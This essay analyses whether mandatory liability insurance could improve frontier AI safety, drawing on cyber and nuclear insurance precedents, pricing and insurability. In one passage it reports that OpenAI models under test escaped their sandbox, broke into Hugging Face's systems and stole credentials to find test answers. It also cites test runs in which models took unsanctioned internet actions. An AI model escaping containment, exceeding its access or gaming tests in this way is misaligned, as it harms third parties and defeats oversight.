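Insurers became more demanding after the losses. They now broadly agree on requiring defences such as *multi-factor authentication* (a second proof of identity in addition to a password) and software that monitors each computer for intruders. Trout says insurers have also begun to scan policyholders' systems continuously for weaknesses, partly through arrangements with cloud providers that already have access to much of the relevant information. In 2021 several large insurers formed CyberAcuView to pool and analyse their data.

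The timing of insurers' requirements matters for AI. While cyber insurers were competing hard for customers, companies could choose a less demanding one. Once losses had made cover scarce and expensive, insurers could set stricter requirements. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that if reinsurers and market authorities had pushed for minimum requirements earlier, insurers might have spread multi-factor authentication in time to limit the surge in ransomware. This is plausible, but it can't be tested, and it is the judgement of people who want to expand the AI insurance market.

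These changes weaken Schwarcz and Wolff's claim that insurers cannot identify useful controls, but not the point that questionnaires miss gaps in those controls. Wider use of a control also doesn't show that insurers caused it, because software companies, regulators and frightened managers were pushing for the same defences. A convincing study would follow similar companies whose insurers began requiring a control at different times, and compare their breaches before and after.

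Trout also points out that cyber insurance is profitable and that insurers have kept total losses under control. That shows they can survive in a fast-changing field, which matters for a mandate. But an insurer can restore its profits by charging more and covering less, so its customers aren't necessarily safer.

### Preventing lawsuits instead of harm

A liability insurer pays when its customer is held legally responsible for an injury, so it gains from anything that makes a successful lawsuit less likely. That includes preventing injuries, but also making them harder to prove.

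Directors' liability insurance covers company leaders when shareholders sue them. Baker and Griffith (2006) interviewed people in that market and found that insurers considered how companies were run when setting prices, but did very little to monitor them afterwards or help them improve. The managers who bought the insurance did not want insurers to supervise them. The interviews explain why insurers stayed passive, but can't measure how much misconduct closer supervision would have prevented.

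Insurers were more active in employment liability, which covers employers sued for discrimination or unfair dismissal. Talesh (2015) found through fieldwork and interviews that these insurers offered employers training, advice lines and model policies. Much of this advice concerned the risk of being sued. An employer that documents every dismissal carefully may win more cases without treating its staff any better. Similarly, an AI developer could write an excellent safety policy without changing the tests it runs.

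After a cyberattack, some insurers provide lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company that was attacked, so that people who sue the company can't use the findings as evidence of negligence. The company then knows less about how to prevent the next attack. Schwarcz and Wolff add that insurers may avoid collecting detailed records of incidents for fear that plaintiffs' lawyers will obtain them. If AI insurers did the same, an insurance mandate could leave the public knowing less about AI accidents.

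Trout accepts that this happens and wants the law to remove the incentive for it. His favourite precedent is workers' compensation, which from the 1910s made American employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of who was at fault. Insurers then had little to gain from arguing over blame and a clear incentive to prevent injuries, and they sent safety engineers into factories. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, but machines and working practices also changed in those years, so the figure doesn't isolate the insurers' effect.

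However, "no-fault" rules don't always increase liability. In workers' compensation, they made employers pay for more injuries. In American car insurance, they limited victims' right to sue the driver who hit them, and Cohen and Dehejia found that these limits increased road deaths by about 6%. Trout's proposal for AI resembles workers' compensation because a developer would have to pay for a covered catastrophe even if it had been careful.

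### How frontier AI compares

These cases suggest that insurers improve safety most when they can easily check whether a customer is being careful. A fuel tank's age is easy to check, and a device can count how often a driver brakes hard. An insurer could likewise test an AI model for dangerous abilities or try to break through its safeguards. It would find it harder to judge whether managers were ignoring warnings, or whether a safety team had enough time before the next release. According to CSIS, insurers currently can't see which models their customers use or whether those customers have the safeguards they claim.

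A mandate could give insurers better access to the few companies that develop frontier models. That access should probably be continuous, because drivers in the driving study went back to their old habits once the monitoring stopped. A company with permanent safety staff might revert more slowly than a driver, but an annual inspection would still miss much of what the company did between visits.

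How an insurer can make its customers safer depends on the number and size of its policies. An insurer with thousands of similar customers can learn from claims which precautions work and put them in a price list, as Michigan's tank insurers did. An insurer with a few very large policies can't learn much from claims, but it can afford to send experts to examine each customer, as nuclear insurers do. Cyber insurers mostly could do neither, because their customers were too varied for a simple price list and many of the policies were too small to pay for a thorough inspection. There are too few frontier developers for insurers to learn much from claims. Insurers could afford to examine each developer only if the law required large policies, so Trout's $2 billion mandate would be more likely to work than one for $100 million.

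Ownership also affects what an insurer tries to do. Harvard's experience complicates Trout's case against captives, because the university owned the insurer whose questions led to the anaesthesia standards. But that insurer dealt with several hospitals, so it could compare them and spread a precaution from one to the rest. This makes it more like the developers' mutual that Trout favours than a captive serving a single company. Unlike doctors, however, who did not gain patients by rushing ahead of safety standards, AI developers may gain customers by releasing a model first.

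The effect of insurance will also depend on whether developers can reduce their liability without reducing harm. Strict liability and mandatory incident reports would make that harder. Some states, including California and Illinois, already require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but federal law does not yet make developers strictly liable for catastrophes. Under ordinary negligence rules, an insurer could still save more by spending on lawyers than on safety engineers.

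On this evidence, an insurance mandate for frontier AI could plausibly reduce some risks, but only if it came with large policies, deep access for insurers to the firms they cover, and rules against hiding incidents. A mandate without those features would be more like cyber insurance in the 2010s. Insurers would probably be most successful at reducing failures that happen often enough to appear in claims, such as an AI agent leaking data or deleting files. None of the studies with a proper comparison group deals with catastrophes.

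### What evidence would settle the question

The ideal study would copy the one in Michigan. Some states would require AI insurance and others would not, and researchers would compare serious incidents in the two groups before and after the requirement began. All developers, insured or not, would have to report incidents in the same way. Otherwise, a fall in reports might only mean that insured companies were disclosing fewer of their incidents. But frontier developers sell their models nationwide, so a mandate in one large state would probably change how they behaved everywhere, leaving no unaffected group for comparison.

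There are also too few frontier developers for the effect of insurance to be easy to detect. Michigan had more than 1,600 leaks a year before it changed its policy, so even a modest improvement stood out. If five developers together reported 50 serious incidents a year, and an insurance mandate reduced the true rate by a fifth, the yearly total would fall to about 40, but it would also vary by about seven from year to year by chance. Researchers would need roughly four years of data from before the mandate and four from after it to be reasonably confident that the drop was real, even if nothing else had changed. Developers would replace their models many times in that period.

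Researchers could learn more quickly from the thousands of businesses that use AI agents. An insurer could introduce continuous monitoring for a randomly chosen half of its customers and compare their losses with those of the other half. To find out whether insurance encourages carelessness, researchers would also need comparable businesses without insurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that the cycle of developing an AI agent, putting it to use and learning from the results takes about eight months, compared with about ten years for cars. Insurers could therefore see the results of a new safeguard much sooner, but those results would also go out of date sooner.

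Insurers can begin checking whether AI systems' test scores predict later losses before any mandate exists. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes basing premiums partly on such scores, which makes sense only if they do. Jin and Vasserman found this kind of link among drivers. Those with the best monitoring scores went on to make about 60% fewer claims than unmonitored drivers, and those with the worst scores made about 40% more. An AI insurer could record each customer's test scores when it sells a policy and compare them with the claims that follow. If customers with good scores had just as many losses as those with poor scores, discounts for high scores would reward developers for passing tests that had little to do with safety.

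## What nuclear power shows about insurance alongside a state licence

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for making a few companies insure against rare disasters. Trout bases his proposals for AI on it, and according to CSIS, Yoshua Bengio does too. Since 1957, American reactor owners have needed both liability insurance and a federal licence, so it is hard to say how much of the industry's safety record is due to the insurers.

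### Why the government stepped in

In the 1950s, utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers would not sell them enough of it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, reviewed this history for Congress in 2021. The final draft, which the commission's chairman approved (Hanson, 2021, *Notation Vote Response Sheet*), lists four obstacles to insuring reactors. A single accident could cost more than insurers could pay. Insurers had no reliable way to predict accidents. They had very few reactors to spread the risk across. They would also collect little money from so few customers.

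The small number of customers is still a problem. About 55 sites each pay an average premium of $1.5 million a year, so the whole industry's premiums would take six years to cover one $500 million claim.

Insurers responded by forming pools, in which many companies each took a small share of every reactor's risk. The pools could offer $60 million of cover. In September 1957, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required reactor owners to show that they could pay claims. They did this by buying the private cover. The government promised another $500 million per accident, and the law capped total liability at the combined $560 million. Public money therefore made up almost 90% of the maximum payout.

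Congress wanted to make sure there was money for victims and to stop the threat of enormous lawsuits from keeping companies out of the industry. Preventing accidents was mainly the licensing authority's job.

In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with money from reactor owners. If an accident cost more than the private policy would pay, every owner would owe part of the rest. When the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, the private and pooled money together passed $560 million. Private insurers supplied $160 million of that, which implies that the pooled charge was at first only about $5 million per reactor. The government's promise then lapsed for large reactors, although it still applies to those under 100 megawatts.

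### Who would pay today

The owner of a large reactor must hold $500 million of private liability insurance for each site, according to the NRC's July 2025 *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The policy pays for injuries, property damage and some environmental clean-up outside the plant. American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance* describes the limit as a lifetime total for the site, so claims from one accident would leave less for the next.

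If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all the large reactors in the country owe up to about $158 million for each reactor they own. The pool has 95 reactors, including one at San Onofre in California that no longer operates. If a court finds that claims may exceed these funds, owners can owe a surcharge of up to 5%.

| Source of money | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private policy for the site | One policy | $0.5 billion |
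| Pooled charge on all owners | 95 × $158 million | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge on all owners | 95 × $7.9 million | $0.75 billion |
| Cap on liability | Sum of the above | about $16.3 billion |
| Anything above the cap | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

The Congressional Research Service (2025) gives the same total. Once payments pass 15% of the fund, a federal court must approve a plan that sets which claims are paid first. Above the cap, victims depend on Congress, which has committed to consider further relief but has not set aside money for it.

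Private insurers supply only about 3% of the $16.3 billion, and reactor owners would have to pay the rest after an accident. Trout notes that nuclear insurance has been profitable and that insurers now pass less of the risk to reinsurers. Yet after inflation they offer no more cover than they did in 1957, when they offered $60 million, or nearly $700 million in today's money. Total cover grew because Congress made reactor owners insure one another.

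### Inspections by insurers and rival operators

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurance companies, writes all the private liability policies for reactors. In 2025 it charged an average of about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor. ANI sends specialist engineers to inspect the sites and gives the owners their reports and recommendations. It uses these inspections to calculate an *Engineering Rating Factor*, which can add a surcharge to the basic premium.

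Trout, who relies mainly on a 2022 dissertation by John Gudgel for these details, says the factor agrees fairly well with the NRC's reports and with the industry's own safety index, which is usually confidential. This suggests ANI can tell safer plants from less safe ones, which most cyber insurers could not do with questionnaires. It doesn't show that ANI finds problems the NRC would miss. The surcharge is unlikely to worry an owner much. A bad rating that raised a $1.1 million premium by 20% would add $220,000 a year at a plant that sells hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of electricity. The inspectors' advice and the risk of losing legally required cover probably matter more than the surcharge.

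Owners also have to insure the plant itself. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of cover per site for stabilising and cleaning up a reactor after an accident. It introduced the rule after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident because it feared that an owner might not be able to afford the clean-up. The only insurer that currently sells this cover is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual that reactor owners set up after the same accident.

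To buy a policy from NEIL, an operator has to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry also created after Three Mile Island. INPO inspects plants, collects good practices and grades operators, and it borrows some of its staff from the plants. It works mostly through peer pressure, since few executives want their rivals to see them ranked last. But NEIL also uses INPO's inspections when it underwrites a plant and sets the premium, so a poor inspection result can cost an operator money.

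When executives at one utility ignored INPO's warnings, INPO took the unusual step of sharing them with the utility's board and the NRC. The chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Trout rightly cites this as evidence of INPO's power, but the NRC's ability to revoke a licence must have made the warnings harder for the board to ignore.

### What insurers paid after Three Mile Island

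On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, near Middletown in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. The accident had no detectable effect on anyone's health, but the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children nearby to leave. The insurers were ready by then, and advanced families money for living expenses. They asked families to return whatever they didn't spend, and families returned several thousand dollars. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages. They later settled a class action over residents' economic losses, and the last lawsuit over the accident ended in 2003.

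The insurers paid about $71 million in all. According to the draft that Hanson approved, $42 million of this went on claims and $29 million, about 40%, on expenses. The private policy in force at the time was worth either $140 million or $160 million, depending on the NRC document, and either amount was enough. The owners of other reactors did not have to contribute, and the United States has not had a larger nuclear accident since, so the pooled charge that now makes up most of the fund has never really been tested.

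Cleaning up the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island took about 12 years and cost roughly $973 million, almost 14 times as much as the insurers paid for harm to the public. Because a meltdown destroys the owner's own plant, a reactor owner has a strong reason to prevent one even if it doesn't care about harm to the public. NEIL, the mutual that Trout recommends as an example, mainly insures this kind of loss. An AI developer has less of its own property at risk, since a model that helped someone spread a disease, for example, would not damage the developer's data centres.

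### How much of the safety came from insurance?

American reactors seem to have become much safer. The estimate mentioned earlier, of one serious accident in about 400 years of reactor operation, comes from a 1981 study that inferred the risk from insurers' premiums. American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island. At the estimated rate, they would have had about ten more accidents that damaged a reactor core, but none has melted down. This comparison would be misleading if the original estimate was far too high.

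It is much harder to say why, because the government tightened its rules after the accident at about the same time that INPO and NEIL appeared. Every commercial power reactor had both a licence and insurance, so researchers have no unlicensed or uninsured reactors for comparison.

Ordinary liability insurers had been covering reactors for more than two decades when the accident happened, which reflects poorly on them. Trout concedes that sceptics have a point here, though he notes that nobody can know how many accidents there would have been without the insurers. He concludes that a mutual is probably better than an ordinary insurer at getting an industry to police itself. That may be right, but the mutual began work when every operator had just been badly frightened, and that fear also contributed to its record.

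In a personal essay, aashishreddy, who favours shared liability, argues instead that INPO emerged partly because operators feared paying for one another's negligence. The dates support Trout's view that shared liability was not enough to make them organise. However, the charge was then about $5 million per reactor, which was too small for a fair test, and the present charge of $158 million might give operators a stronger reason to organise. Trout's own explanation, that operators respond to premiums paid in advance, also has a weakness, because they had been paying liability premiums since 1957 without setting up anything like INPO.

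The backlash after the accident is a simpler explanation. Trout adds that the threat of stricter regulation may have been essential to keeping the operators' self-policing effective. If so, insurers helped to organise the self-policing, but operators kept it up because they feared the government would step in.

A shared reputation also gave operators a reason to keep secrets. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, evidence damaging to both companies began to emerge. Other reactor owners pressed them to settle, and the case ended abruptly. Members of a developers' mutual could also be tempted to keep evidence secret after an AI accident, when outsiders would most need to know what had gone wrong.

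On balance, the record supports insurance as an addition to a licence. Insurance gives reactors a second set of inspectors, and it got money to evacuated families within days. The record does not support replacing the licensing agency, and Trout himself says that insurance cannot fully substitute for regulation. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of reactor licensing and safety oversight, with more flexible rules (NRC, 2026). If the final version led to fewer government inspections, insurers might have to catch more of the problems, but meltdowns are so rare that it could take decades to find out whether they had succeeded.

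### Is the cap a subsidy?

Reactor owners get a limit on their liability in return for buying all this cover. The anti-nuclear group Clamshell Alliance's *Inadequate Accident Insurance* calls the limit a subsidy, arguing that nobody believes the required insurance would cover a serious accident. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan lends some support to that argument, because it caused more than $200 billion in damage, at least 12 times the present American cap. The draft that Hanson approved acknowledges that damage from an unlikely but severe accident could exceed the available money.

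According to the same draft, the Price-Anderson Act has achieved its aims at negligible cost to the public. This fairly describes what the government has paid so far. But reactor owners can benefit from a limit on what the industry owes, combined with a promise to consider helping after a disaster, even if neither is ever used.

The size of any subsidy depends on the probability of a severe accident, which nobody knows. Suppose each reactor had a 1-in-100,000 chance a year of causing $200 billion of damage. The expected loss above the cap would be about $1.8 million per reactor each year, which is more than ANI charges to insure a typical single-reactor site. If the chance were one in a million, the expected loss would be about $180,000. Some of this loss would fall on the public even without a cap, since no utility could pay $200 billion. Victims might collect more from the pool than from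 suing one bankrupt company, provided the other owners paid. Clamshell Alliance objects that the law is unclear about what would happen if those owners couldn't or wouldn't pay.

Sharing the cost among owners also weakens the incentive to prevent accidents. The $16.3 billion cap itself should do little to weaken it, by Trout's reasoning, because the cap is probably more than most utilities could pay anyway. But the utility responsible for an accident owes only the same charge per reactor as every other owner, about $166 million with the surcharge. A company with one reactor could cause the largest accident the system covers and pay about 1% of the bill. Most of the incentive that liability would otherwise provide therefore has to come from the threat of losing the plant, the licence and the respect of other operators.

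An AI pool could avoid this, as Friedman's proposal does, by making the developer that caused the disaster pay first.

### Five developers instead of 95 reactors

The nuclear formula would raise little money for AI. If five frontier developers each owed $158 million, the pool would total $790 million. That is less than the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold for property damage, so the pool could run out before an accident counted as catastrophic. A $500 million private policy would bring the total to $1.29 billion, only $290 million above the threshold.

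Developers could owe more. Five of them would have to contribute $3 billion each to match the $15 billion that reactor owners would provide. CSIS describes a rough design from a July 2026 report by insurers and AI researchers, in which about $500 million of private cover would pay first, followed by an industry pool in the low tens of billions. A $20 billion pool would cost five developers $4 billion each. The largest technology companies could afford that, but it would strain a start-up that depends on investors.

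Collecting the money after a disaster would make this worse. Utilities would still have customers who needed electricity, whereas a frightening AI accident might drive investors and customers away from every developer at once. If one of five equal contributors failed to pay, the pool would lose a fifth of its money. Collecting at least part of the money in advance would be safer, which is another argument for a mutual.

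CSIS sees a deeper difference between nuclear power and AI in how the harm spreads. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all at fixed sites, run by a small number of companies and overseen by a single federal agency. An accident happens at one known place, so officials can easily tell whether it should trigger the fund. A defect in a widely used AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses in different industries, with no regulator in common. Officials would have to decide whether those losses counted as one event and how to divide the cost between the developer and the companies using its model.

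This is a strong objection to copying Price-Anderson for every kind of AI failure. It is weaker for a law limited to frontier developers, because there are only a few of them and an inspector could easily find their offices and main data centres. If a model escaped during testing and attacked a hospital network, investigators might be able to trace the damage to one company, as they traced the Hugging Face breach to OpenAI. Tracing would be harder if a terrorist used a model's advice for one of many steps in building a weapon. It could be impossible if the model ran on private computers from weights that anyone could download.

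Even for the few companies it suits, the nuclear precedent relies on a state licence that American frontier developers do not need. ANI and INPO inspect plants that cannot legally operate without the NRC's permission. Registration under the FRONTIER Act would not be a comparable licence. An AI insurer could copy ANI's inspections, but it would have no agency to report to that could withdraw a developer's licence.

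## Whether the risks of frontier AI can be priced and covered

The first insurers of nuclear reactors had no accident data, so they pooled the risk and kept their policies small. Insurers considering frontier AI also lack data, and the technology changes much faster. Insurers often judge whether a private market can cover a new kind of risk by using nine tests that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out in 1982.

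### Berliner's nine tests

The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's international think tank, applied the tests to generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. It looked at losses involving businesses that use the technology.

| Test | What an insurer needs | The difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance | Without systematic checks on a model's output, insurers can't tell whether its failures are random |
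| Maximum possible loss | A worst case it could survive | Faulty or malicious code could disrupt services on a huge scale |
| Average loss | Claims of moderate size | Fines and large-scale misinformation could make typical claims expensive |
| Loss frequency | Enough similar losses to estimate how often they happen | Data are scarce and businesses use AI in very different ways |
| Information asymmetry | Customers who don't know far more about the risk than it does | Insurers struggle to check customers' systems and safeguards |
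| Adequate premiums | A price that covers its costs and that customers can afford | Uncertainty pushes up the price, which small firms may be unable to pay |
| Acceptable limits | Policies large enough to be worth buying | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | A policy might pay for harmful or biased content |
| Legality | Clear and settled law | Copyright, liability and AI laws are still changing |

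*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), the association's summary of its research, lists three main problems: the maximum possible loss, the average loss and information asymmetry. CSIS at one point lists loss frequency as a problem instead of average loss, but the association expects AI failures to become frequent enough to study in the medium term. The association also calls its ratings subjective and says insurers can still cover these risks with new kinds of policy and better ways of assessing customers.

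The evidence on information asymmetry is fairly good. The association surveyed 600 people who make insurance decisions for businesses in six countries, and those whose firms had already suffered severe AI failures were the most interested in buying cover. Adverse selection would produce this pattern, although a bad experience could also make a careful firm more cautious.

The evidence on average loss is weaker. CSIS cites losses ranging from the 812 Canadian dollars that a chatbot's mistake cost Air Canada to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a lawsuit. It attributes both to AI systems confidently producing false content, but the lawsuit was about copyright. An insurer could price the two risks separately, as insurers do with minor car accidents and factory fires.

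Under a mandate for frontier developers, an insurer could inspect the handful of developers closely and might learn enough to meet the information test. The frequency test would be harder to meet, because catastrophes are rare and there are few developers. A policy limit helps with the maximum possible loss, since an insurer that sells a $500 million policy owes no more than that in damages, however large the disaster. But victims would have to seek the rest of their compensation elsewhere.

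### What insurers sell in late 2026

Most business policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, an arrangement insurers call *silent* cover. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is covered this way, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Courts tend to interpret ambiguous policies in the customer's favour, as Trout notes, so insurers may have to pay for AI losses they never priced. Customers may also have less cover than they expect, since more than 60% of the medium-sized and large firms in the Geneva Association survey believed their policies already covered generative AI.

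Insurers are responding with exclusions. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has introduced three optional forms for general liability policies. The National Law Review describes what each one removes:

- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) arising from generative AI.
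- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under the cover for a firm's products and completed work.

By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses, according to press reports that CSIS cites. More than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. W.R. Berkley proposed especially broad wording that would exclude any claim involving the "actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, an insurer could refuse to pay merely because the person suing had mentioned AI.

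Some insurers with approval to exclude AI may never do so. AIG says it has no current plans to exclude it. Hindustan Times reports that Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told leading insurers in October that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise its clients to look for cover elsewhere.

CSIS also uses a table adapted from Aon to show how far insurers have withdrawn from covering AI risks. The table compares 14 risks with eight types of policy, and about 80% of the combinations have no standard cover. That figure is misleading because businesses usually hold several policies, and a risk needs to fall under only one of them. An employment policy, for example, isn't meant to cover a product recall. Aon also published the original table in 2023, before the new exclusions existed, so it can't show their effect.

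The evidence of a shortage is stronger at the top of the market. Specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that OpenAI had secured only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025. Anthropic's copyright settlement alone was five times that amount. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but that this much cover doesn't exist.

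Anthropic told investors much the same when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. It warned that after a catastrophic AI incident, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have enough capacity or expertise to cover the harm, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company also said it might be unable to get some AI cover at a reasonable price, or at all, the National Law Review reports. Companies have a legal incentive to be pessimistic in these filings, since investors may sue over risks they weren't told about. Still, the warning is consistent with the cover OpenAI has managed to buy.

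### One failure, thousands of claims

Insurance works best when one customer's loss doesn't make another's more likely. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a $1 million limit, and each customer has a 1% chance a year of losing the full amount. If the losses are independent, the insurer should expect about 100 claims a year, and almost every year will bring between 70 and 130. $130 million would nearly always cover a year's claims.

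Now suppose all 10,000 customers rely on the same AI model, which has a 1% chance each year of a defect that hits every one of them. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but in 99 years out of 100 the insurer pays nothing, and in the remaining year it owes $10 billion. The insurer therefore needs about 77 times as much capital. If investors wanted an extra 5% a year for putting $10 billion at risk, customers would have to pay $500 million on top of the $100 million in expected claims.

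Kevin Kalinich of Aon says insurers can't afford a single mistake by an AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. A faulty model used in hiring, lending and medicine could cause claims in all three industries at once. Reinsurance would help less than usual, because other insurers' customers would be using the same model.

Cyber insurers have survived correlated losses on a smaller scale. In 2024, a failure at the security company CrowdStrike disrupted computers around the world and caused insured losses of between $400 million and $1.5 billion. Trout reports that premiums barely changed. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion without destabilizing the market. However, cyber insurers limited those losses with exclusions and low coverage limits for catastrophes, so their record shows only that they can handle correlated losses up to a certain size.

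Requiring five developers to buy insurance would create only five policies, but an insurer might also cover thousands of businesses that use those developers' models. One defect could then trigger claims from the developer and many of its customers. Making the developer exclusively liable would reduce the overlap in liability claims, but businesses could still claim under their own policies for damage they suffer.

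### The breach at Hugging Face

The July 2026 breach shows how hard it can be to work out which insurance policy should pay. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that someone had got into its live systems, stolen credentials and spent most of four days moving around its internal clusters. On 21 July, OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking abilities in a sealed environment with their safeguards switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software containing them, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face in search of the test answers.

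The known losses were modest. CSIS says the models touched no customer data and "nothing was stolen", although its own account includes the stolen credentials. Hugging Face also had to investigate the breach and secure its systems, but CSIS does not say how much that cost.

Which policies might respond depends on their exact wording. In general terms, the possibilities are:

| Policy | Why it might pay | Why it might not |
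|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's cyber insurance | An outsider broke into its systems | The costs might fall below the deductible |
| OpenAI's cyber insurance | A few policies cover security harm that a firm's AI agent causes to others | Trout says such cover is unusual |
| OpenAI's errors and omissions insurance, which covers faulty technology or services | Hugging Face could allege that OpenAI ran the test negligently | Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, and the policy might cover only acts by human users |
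| OpenAI's general liability insurance | It covers accidental harm to strangers | Nobody was hurt and there was no reported physical damage |

Whether an insurer pays a claim could depend on how the policy defines "user". After the breach, a review with input from about 700 security chiefs advised companies to check that definition in their policies. If "user" means an employee or contractor, the insurer may owe nothing for what an AI agent did on its own.

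Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of the models' actions and $100 million of computing power to improve the AI community's defences. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its study. A liability insurer might refuse to fund such a contribution unless a court ordered it. A $100 million court award would be twice the largest specialist policy and a third of OpenAI's reported cover.

An insurance mandate aimed at incidents like this would have to require cover for harm to third parties, including harm an AI agent causes during testing.

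### What a large policy would cost

From conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that a few might sell catastrophe cover of several hundred million dollars for 6–10% of the policy limit a year. At that rate, $500 million of cover would cost $30–50 million. Other kinds of insurance are far cheaper:

| Type of cover | Yearly premium as a share of the limit | Cost of $500 million at that rate |
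|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 0.05–0.5% | $0.25–2.5 million |
| Nuclear liability for a site with one reactor | About 0.2% | $1.1 million |
| Technology errors and omissions | 0.3–3% | $1.5–15 million |
| Frontier AI catastrophes (estimate) | 6–10% | $30–50 million |

Insurers usually aim to pay out 40–60% of their premiums in claims. At that rate, the AI price would imply that each developer had a full $500 million loss once every 17 to 42 years, or one every three to eight years among five developers. Much of the premium would probably pay for insurers' uncertainty and for the money they have to keep at risk, though they may fear losses that frequent.

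Trout expects the supply of insurance to fail for coverage much above $500 million. Insurers in a new market usually learn from small claims first, but here the first catastrophe could use up the whole policy. There are also too few developers to spread the cost across, and almost no court rulings that insurers could use to estimate how much a developer would owe.

The insurance industry as a whole has enough money to sell large policies to frontier AI developers. American property and liability insurers hold about $1.1 trillion beyond what they expect to owe, and five $2 billion policies would put less than 1% of it at risk. That money also has to support all their other policies, but insurers already sell airlines policies in the low billions of dollars. They are reluctant, however, to commit so much to a few similar companies whose risks they can't estimate.

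At the same rates, a $2 billion policy would cost $120–200 million a year. The largest developers could afford that, but if a law required it immediately, they might find no one willing to sell it. This is why Trout combines his mandate with a developers' mutual or a forced pool. Legislators could also start at about $500 million, which should still be enough to get insurers' close attention, and raise the requirement as insurers gained experience.

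These figures are rough. A mandate might attract more sellers than he expects, since they would know that developers had to buy.

### Can tests replace a history of losses?

Insurers with no past claims to work from could try to set prices by testing the models. Munich Re already does this for ordinary errors. It agrees on an error rate with the customer and pays if the model exceeds it. Such errors are frequent enough to measure. With ten thousand past decisions, an insurer can estimate a 2% error rate to within about 0.3 percentage points.

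Catastrophic failures are much harder to measure. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a dangerous failure, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3% per test. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests without such a failure. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model, and the tests might not resemble real use.

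Insurers can learn more from near misses. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs (about 8%). The true rate for similar tests is probably between 5% and 14%. An insurer could use such figures to estimate how often containment fails, but it would still have to guess how often a failure causes a billion-dollar loss.

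Joerg Proeve, an insurance adviser, writes in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* that an insurer needs a test whose results predict how often losses occur, how much they cost and how they add up across its customers. He hasn't seen a public demonstration of such a test. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re similarly found in June 2026 that current AI evaluations were unfit for underwriting.

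Insurers can also have trouble getting access to the models they would cover. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities, so underwriters couldn't examine it properly. A mandate could require developers to give their insurers access. But Proeve, who has worked at a cyber insurer, says insurers sometimes prefer not to look, because if they find a weakness in a customer's systems and do nothing, someone may sue them. A mandate that relied on inspections would need to specify what insurers must do with what they find.

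### Risks that insurers see coming

Trout examined how insurers priced catastrophes in four fields and concluded that they cope much better with risks they recognise, even when the probabilities are very uncertain. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Some thought their policies excluded pandemics, but courts disagreed.

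Terrorism also surprised insurers. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers typically included it in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the price of each dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare Airport then rose more than 275-fold. Governments and financial markets had also failed to foresee attacks on that scale, so Trout doesn't think insurers did any worse than other institutions.

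His distinction is useful but a little generous to insurers. He counts the cyber losses of 2020 and 2021 as a side effect of the pandemic, which insurers could not have foreseen. But criminals had been using ransomware for years, and insurers still underestimated it. Nuclear insurers count as a success partly because no American accident has ever used up a policy's coverage.

Several AI dangers are already well known, including help with weapons, attacks on infrastructure and models that escape from tests. If Trout is right, insurers should be able to set some price for them. He would also require insurers to look systematically for new threats. But an insurer that recognises a danger may exclude it from coverage. Insurers did this with terrorism after 2001, and the Insurance Services Office was drafting exclusions for AI agents before the Hugging Face breach became public. Trout's mandate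 would therefore ban exclusions for the dangers it names.

### Selling the risk to investors

A *catastrophe bond* passes a risk to investors instead of an insurer. Under the proposal in AI Frontiers, investors would put money into a separate company, which would hold it in safe assets. The developer would pay them a yearly *coupon*, much like an insurance premium. If a specified disaster happened, the investors would lose some or all of their money, which would go towards the damage.

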